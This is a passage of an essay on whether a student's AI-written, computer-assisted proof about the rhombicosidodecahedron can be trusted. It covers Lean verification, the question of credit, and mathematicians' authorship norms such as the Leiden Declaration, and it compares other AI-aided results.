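Lean has already made mistakes less likely in some of the results these proofs share. The lemma that lets both shadows have the same centre applies to any convex solid with central symmetry, and the first Noperthedron version includes a proof of it. The global theorem, which excludes boxes away from the coincident poses, is similarly general. The programs for the rhombicosidodecahedron can rely on these results if they apply them correctly, but each program still needs its own argument near the coincident poses.

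How much the programs' agreement proves also depends on the kind of answer they give. If three programs calculate the same 20-digit number, a mistake is unlikely, because different bugs would almost never produce the same digits. These programs only had to report that no passage exists, which their authors already expected.

A stronger comparison would examine the calculations themselves. One could run all three programs on the same few thousand random poses and compare their values for how far the inner shadow sticks out. One could also test the boxes from Hervay's proof with Jung's code. If the code rejected some, they might only be too large for its test, but anyone could then examine them individually.

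### What a Lean proof would add

MathWorld lists no Lean proof for the rhombicosidodecahedron. The Reservoir README for *Rupert.lean*, Renshaw and Reed's companion project, doesn't mention one either and describes the project as work in progress.

Such a proof would settle the main open question about Hervay's proof, whose Python checker leaves the zoom-cover cells to the Rust program. It would also make the origin of Jung's code irrelevant, because Lean's kernel would reject any invalid step even if Claude wrote the search, the checker and the Lean proof.

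Mathematicians have also used machines to check other computer-assisted proofs. In *An End-To-End Verification of Keller's Conjecture*, Gallicchio, Codel and colleagues (2026) verified a proof about tilings of space by equal cubes, including both the reduction to a finite problem and the computer's solution of that problem. They split the symmetry arguments between Lean and another proof-checking system because neither suited all of them. A machine-checked proof for the rhombicosidodecahedron, which has 120 symmetries, would also need a careful reduction.

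The blow-up would need more work as well. Suppose we look straight onto a square face, then tilt the outer copy by a small angle β and the inner copy by β − s about the same axis. As in Hervay's case, a corner that comes from a side-on vertex has to show that the inner copy doesn't fit. With edges of length 2, it sticks out by

τ²(cos(β − s) − cos β) ≈ τ² · s(β − s/2).

Dividing by s leaves β − s/2, which still goes to zero as both angles shrink. Near this view, the proof therefore has to magnify the poses a second time. The Noperthedron has no mirror planes and avoids this problem.

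Finally, someone would have to check that the Lean statement describes the right solid. This is easy for the Noperthedron, because its list of vertices is its definition, but mathematicians define the rhombicosidodecahedron by its faces. In July 2025, Myers asked in the forum thread whether the project should also prove that its coordinates give the intended polyhedra. A short extra proof could show that the rhombicosidodecahedron's 60 points form a solid with the right faces, or a reader could compare the points with the published coordinates.

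## Must an author understand the proof?

Jung Gi-hyo told Korea JoongAng Daily that he is not at a level where he can "independently verify every detail" of his paper. He trusts the conclusion anyway, because another paper reached it at about the same time by a different approach.

The newspaper asked mathematicians for their views. Seo In-suk of Seoul National University said an author must understand every aspect of a paper and be able to answer questions about it. Seo said AI doesn't change this, and that the work is a complete academic achievement only if the author personally understands and strengthens the arguments. Oum Sang-il, who leads the Discrete Mathematics Group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, said posting a paper on a repository publicly records its date but doesn't guarantee that its contents are valid. Choi Kyu-dong of the Ulsan National Institute of Science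 & Technology said the paper raises the question of whether to judge academic training and scholarly merit separately.

Online, some people marvelled that a middle school student could take on such specialised research. Others doubted that he understood what he had written.

The dispute mixes three separate questions: whether the theorem is true, who deserves credit for it, and what Jung has learned. A theorem can be true even if its author understands little of the proof, and a student can learn a lot from a proof that turns out to be wrong.

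### Is the theorem true?

Jung is confident because his result agrees with the other paper, probably Hervay's. That agreement is a reason to believe the theorem, but it can't show that Jung's program is right.

Seo's standard offers some protection here, since an author who understands each step may notice a missing case that the program's output doesn't reveal. But an author's understanding doesn't guarantee a correct proof, and a proof can be correct without it. Two attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, show this. Both came out on 20 November 2026.

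Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found one of the proofs with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Internazionale's *L'ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean confirmed the next day that the statement and the proof were correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT repeated the checks, one of which took more than 72 hours. Colleagues of Alpöge then used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and Lean accepted that version too. But Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said nobody yet knows why the theorem is true.

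Alessandro Masullo wrote the other attempt, a 940-page draft, without AI. He had worked on it for almost 12 years, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Mathematicians using AI models found problems in the draft within about eight hours of its release. Alpöge's proof passed, although Masullo surely knows his own argument better than anyone knows Alpöge's 17 million lines.

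Jung's proof has no Lean version, so confidence in it depends on people who can read the argument and the code. Seo's demand therefore matters more for Jung than for Alpöge.

Under a reasonable version of Seo's standard, an author would have to explain why each test is valid, why the boxes cover every pose and what happens near the coincident poses. The author wouldn't have to look at every box, since nobody understands a computer-assisted proof that way, and Steininger and Yurkevich didn't inspect their 18 million individually.

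The newspaper doesn't report which details Jung can't verify. If he can't follow the argument for the coincident poses, he can't vouch for the hardest part of the proof. If he only means that he hasn't traced every line of the code, he is closer to a mathematician who relies on someone else's software.

Oum's warning applies to Hervay's preprint as much as to Jung's. Posting a paper publicly does let strangers look for mistakes, but this adds confidence only if competent people actually look. Choi's distinction doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

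### Who deserves the credit?

The posting dates matter mainly for credit. Hervay posted first, so Jung can claim at most a second proof, perhaps an independent one. A second proof is valuable if it holds up without the first. But if the only reason to believe Jung's conclusion is that Hervay reached it too, Jung's paper adds no evidence for the theorem.

Jung chose the topic, directed the work and reviewed the results, while Claude generated the code. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes dividing credit in such cases by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The author would get credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts or taking mathematical responsibility.

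By this test, Jung would probably get no credit for the code. He would get only a little for choosing the problem, because others had already worked on the 2021 conjecture. An idea of his own for handling the coincident poses would count for far more. Jung's statement limits how much mathematical responsibility he can take.

Guo's test is awkward because standard tools improve from month to month, so the same contribution could earn credit in January and none in December. It also doesn't account for the other people who had access to similar tools and didn't post a proof. Jung's decision to try had some value, even if carrying it out required little mathematics from him.

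Choi's question suggests judging the paper without regard to its author's age or degrees, so that a correct proof would earn a ninth grader as much credit as a professor. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, an opinion article, argues for a related change, giving less weight to the volume of results and more to human judgment about which questions and answers matter. The best reply comes from Seo's standard. An author's ability to answer questions is a sign of training, but it also matters because a reader who gets stuck needs someone to ask. The reader could ask Claude, but an explanation that Claude composes afterwards may not match what the program does.

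The criticism of Jung doesn't have to rest on his age, because established mathematicians face it too. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand.

The strongest case for Conrad's view is based on the purpose of mathematics. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. If he is right, a proof that no one understands does not achieve that goal, even if Lean accepts it.

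András Juhász of Oxford takes a different view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both. Like Scholze, he values understanding, but on his view it doesn't have to come from the author or arrive before publication. Alpöge's proof is already a test of this view. Four days after he posted it, three mathematicians started a joint project on Terence Tao's blog to rewrite it so that people can follow it.

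### What has Jung learned?

Juhász complains that recent statements often conflate the aim of research, the value of mathematics in education, and mathematicians' fears for their jobs and the status quo. The comments about Jung conflate research and education. His admirers treat the paper as evidence of exceptional ability, while his critics dismiss the result because of his limited understanding. The paper alone can't show how much he learned. He might have learned a lot about projections and symmetry, or mainly how to direct Claude.

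Seo's test works best for this question. A teacher could ask Jung why five angles are enough to describe a pose, why smaller boxes never rule out a coincident pose, or what his program should do with a solid that has a passage. None of these questions requires university mathematics, and he could answer them well without being able to verify every detail. He could therefore fall short of Seo's standard for an author and still have learned more than he would from an ordinary school project.

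Choi's separation also helps here. A university that wants to know about Jung's training would need to talk to him, whatever it thinks of the theorem.

For comparison, Connor Hill, a 17-year-old from Pennsylvania, used his own algorithm and a computer-assisted proof to complete the list of noble polyhedra, solids whose faces are all congruent and whose vertices all have the same arrangement of faces. The list has 146 isolated examples, of which mathematicians knew only 61 in 2020. The work won him the $250,000 first prize in the 2026 Regeneron Science Talent Search. Jagran Josh's *17-Year-Old Pennsylvania Student Uses Custom Computer Algorithm To Identify 146 3D Shapes* reports that Hill turned the geometry into polynomial equations, which left the computer a finite number of cases. That account of his method is better evidence of learning than Jung's published remarks, which describe who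 did what but not how the proof works.

Students at the California Institute of Technology ran into the same problem on a larger scale. They planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems. Several thousand people signed an open letter against the event, fearing that AI companies would take credit for the students' efforts and that the event would produce a lot of worthless mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the compromise that followed, in which the teams would spend 40 hours looking for new proofs of old results, and some would then spend two months revising and writing up their work with mentors. Jung had no mentor, and he could publish without going back over the proof with someone who could question him.

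### Liam Price and Benjamin Grayzel

Two other people without research careers in mathematics also used AI to solve open problems, both posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Experts checked both solutions.

Liam Price, who is 23 and has no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT a 60-year-old problem about primitive sets. These are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up 1/(n log n) for every number n in the set. He conjectured that the highest possible score falls to 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows.

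Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt and knew nothing about the problem's history. "I didn't know what the problem was," he said. The answer looked right to him, so he sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. Barreto saw that it was important and told experts.

One of them was Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, who had tried to prove the conjecture himself. Lichtman described the raw proof as "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it to bring out the main idea, a formula well known in related areas that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question. Scientific American credits Price with the solution in its headline, but attributes the new method to the AI and the clearer proof to Lichtman and Tao.

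Benjamin Grayzel did more of the work himself. He was a master's student in computer science at Dartmouth College and had studied mathematics as an undergraduate. He picked Erdős problem 659 because he could understand it, expected a solution to be fairly easy to verify, and saw that few people had worked on it. He traced the problem to its original source in the back pages of a library book.

The problem asks for a way to place n points in the plane so that any four of them have at least three different distances between them, but the whole set has few different distances, at most a constant times n/√(log n). Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed a solution. Grayzel checked it with AI over several rounds and then worked through the parts he could understand, according to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem*. He took it to two professors, Peter Doyle and then Peter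 Winkler, and Winkler confirmed that it solved the problem. Tao and other reviewers later verified it.

Gemini's solution uses a regular lattice of points that others had already proposed. Four points with only two different distances between them can form six shapes. Earlier work had shown that five of these do not occur in the lattice, and Gemini's solution ruled out the sixth.

Such an argument can be short. For example, one of the six shapes consists of four corners of a regular pentagon, and the ratio of its two distances is the golden ratio τ. If the squares of all the distances in a lattice are whole numbers, the ratio of any two of those squares is rational. But τ² is irrational, so the lattice can't contain this shape. A person can check this step in a minute but can't follow 38 hours of calculation by hand.

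The reviewers recognised that ruling out the last shape was new, but noted that the AI might have drawn on earlier attempts. Grayzel calls the line between an AI's original work and its use of existing literature "fuzzy". He wrote a blog post to explain the problem and its solution to a wider audience.

Neither Grayzel nor Price could vouch for his whole proof when he first received it. Grayzel checked what he could understand, much as Jung says he did with his own paper, and Price checked less. But both took their proofs to people who could judge them, and Dartmouth and Scientific American name the experts who did. Korea JoongAng Daily names nobody who has verified Jung's proof, which would also be harder to verify because an expert would have to examine a program as well as a written argument.

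Winkler agrees with Seo that it is critical to understand AI-generated answers fully. He still praised Grayzel for finding a good problem and following it through.

### The rules on authorship

The main statement of mathematicians' own standards is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). A 16-person working group drafted it after a conference in the Netherlands and published it on 2 June. More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Its recommendations don't bind Jung or the repository he used.

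Under the Leiden Declaration, credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community", and only the human authors are responsible for correct arguments and complete citations. Jung is his paper's only author, so he bears all of this responsibility. He can't pass it to Claude, and Hervay's agreement doesn't relieve him of it.

However, the text does not require an author to understand every step. Its drafters say that proofs provide, among other things, an understanding of why a conclusion is true. They also suggest that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of central arguments, formal verification or an outside review before submission. Jung could meet some of these requirements with help. The drafters also ask mathematicians to welcome newcomers and make their standards explicit, which is more useful to a ninth grader than general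 doubts about whether he understands his work.

Another recommendation is to disclose AI use in a separate section of the paper. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. He begins the essay by disclosing that he used an OpenAI model to find facts, legal precedents and forgotten words and to help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself. In a similar note, Jung could describe separately what Claude contributed to the search, the checker and the written argument, so that a reviewer would know where to look first.

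Citing earlier work is harder when an AI model has supplied the ideas, because the author may not know where they came from. Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration*, a reply to the document, that ordinary citations already omit some of this history, because mathematicians normally cite the results they use directly but not the results those depend on.

Publishers have firmer rules. Most follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work, as Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains. The Association for Computing Machinery requires every author to be an identifiable human, according to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. Jung's paper follows this part of the rules because its only listed author is human.

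OpenAI listed only the company's name on its paper about the Erdős unit distance problem. Its researcher Sébastien Bubeck explained that the whole company had achieved the result. Prothom Alo's *এআইয়ের সহায়তায় লেখা গবেষণাপত্রের মালিক কে* reports that OpenAI released hundreds more mathematics papers in October, again without naming a human author. Internazionale counted 722. Several researchers and mathematicians said they couldn't understand many of the proofs. OpenAI claims no academic credit for these papers and has asked scientists to review them and try to understand them.

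The mathematician Timothy Gowers objects to reserving authorship for humans. In an argument quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*, he imagines a future AI that reads the literature and solves many of the problems it finds, and he thinks such a system should be able to count as an author. Jung's case is different because he chose the problem and directed the work. Listing Claude as an author would make its contribution clearer, but readers would still need a person who can answer for the proof.

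David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, argues that people can't take moral responsibility for something they don't understand, so they shouldn't publish AI-generated work that no human understands. Brian Earp, a bioethicist at the National University of Singapore, proposes addressing this concern by having at least one person serve as a "certifying author", who checks and confirms the final results. Prothom Alo reports both views.

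Earp's proposal still requires someone to understand the work, but not necessarily the person who started it. Lichtman and Tao in effect did this for Price's proof, and Winkler did it for Grayzel's. Jung would need a mathematician willing to do the same for his paper, or enough time to learn to do it himself.
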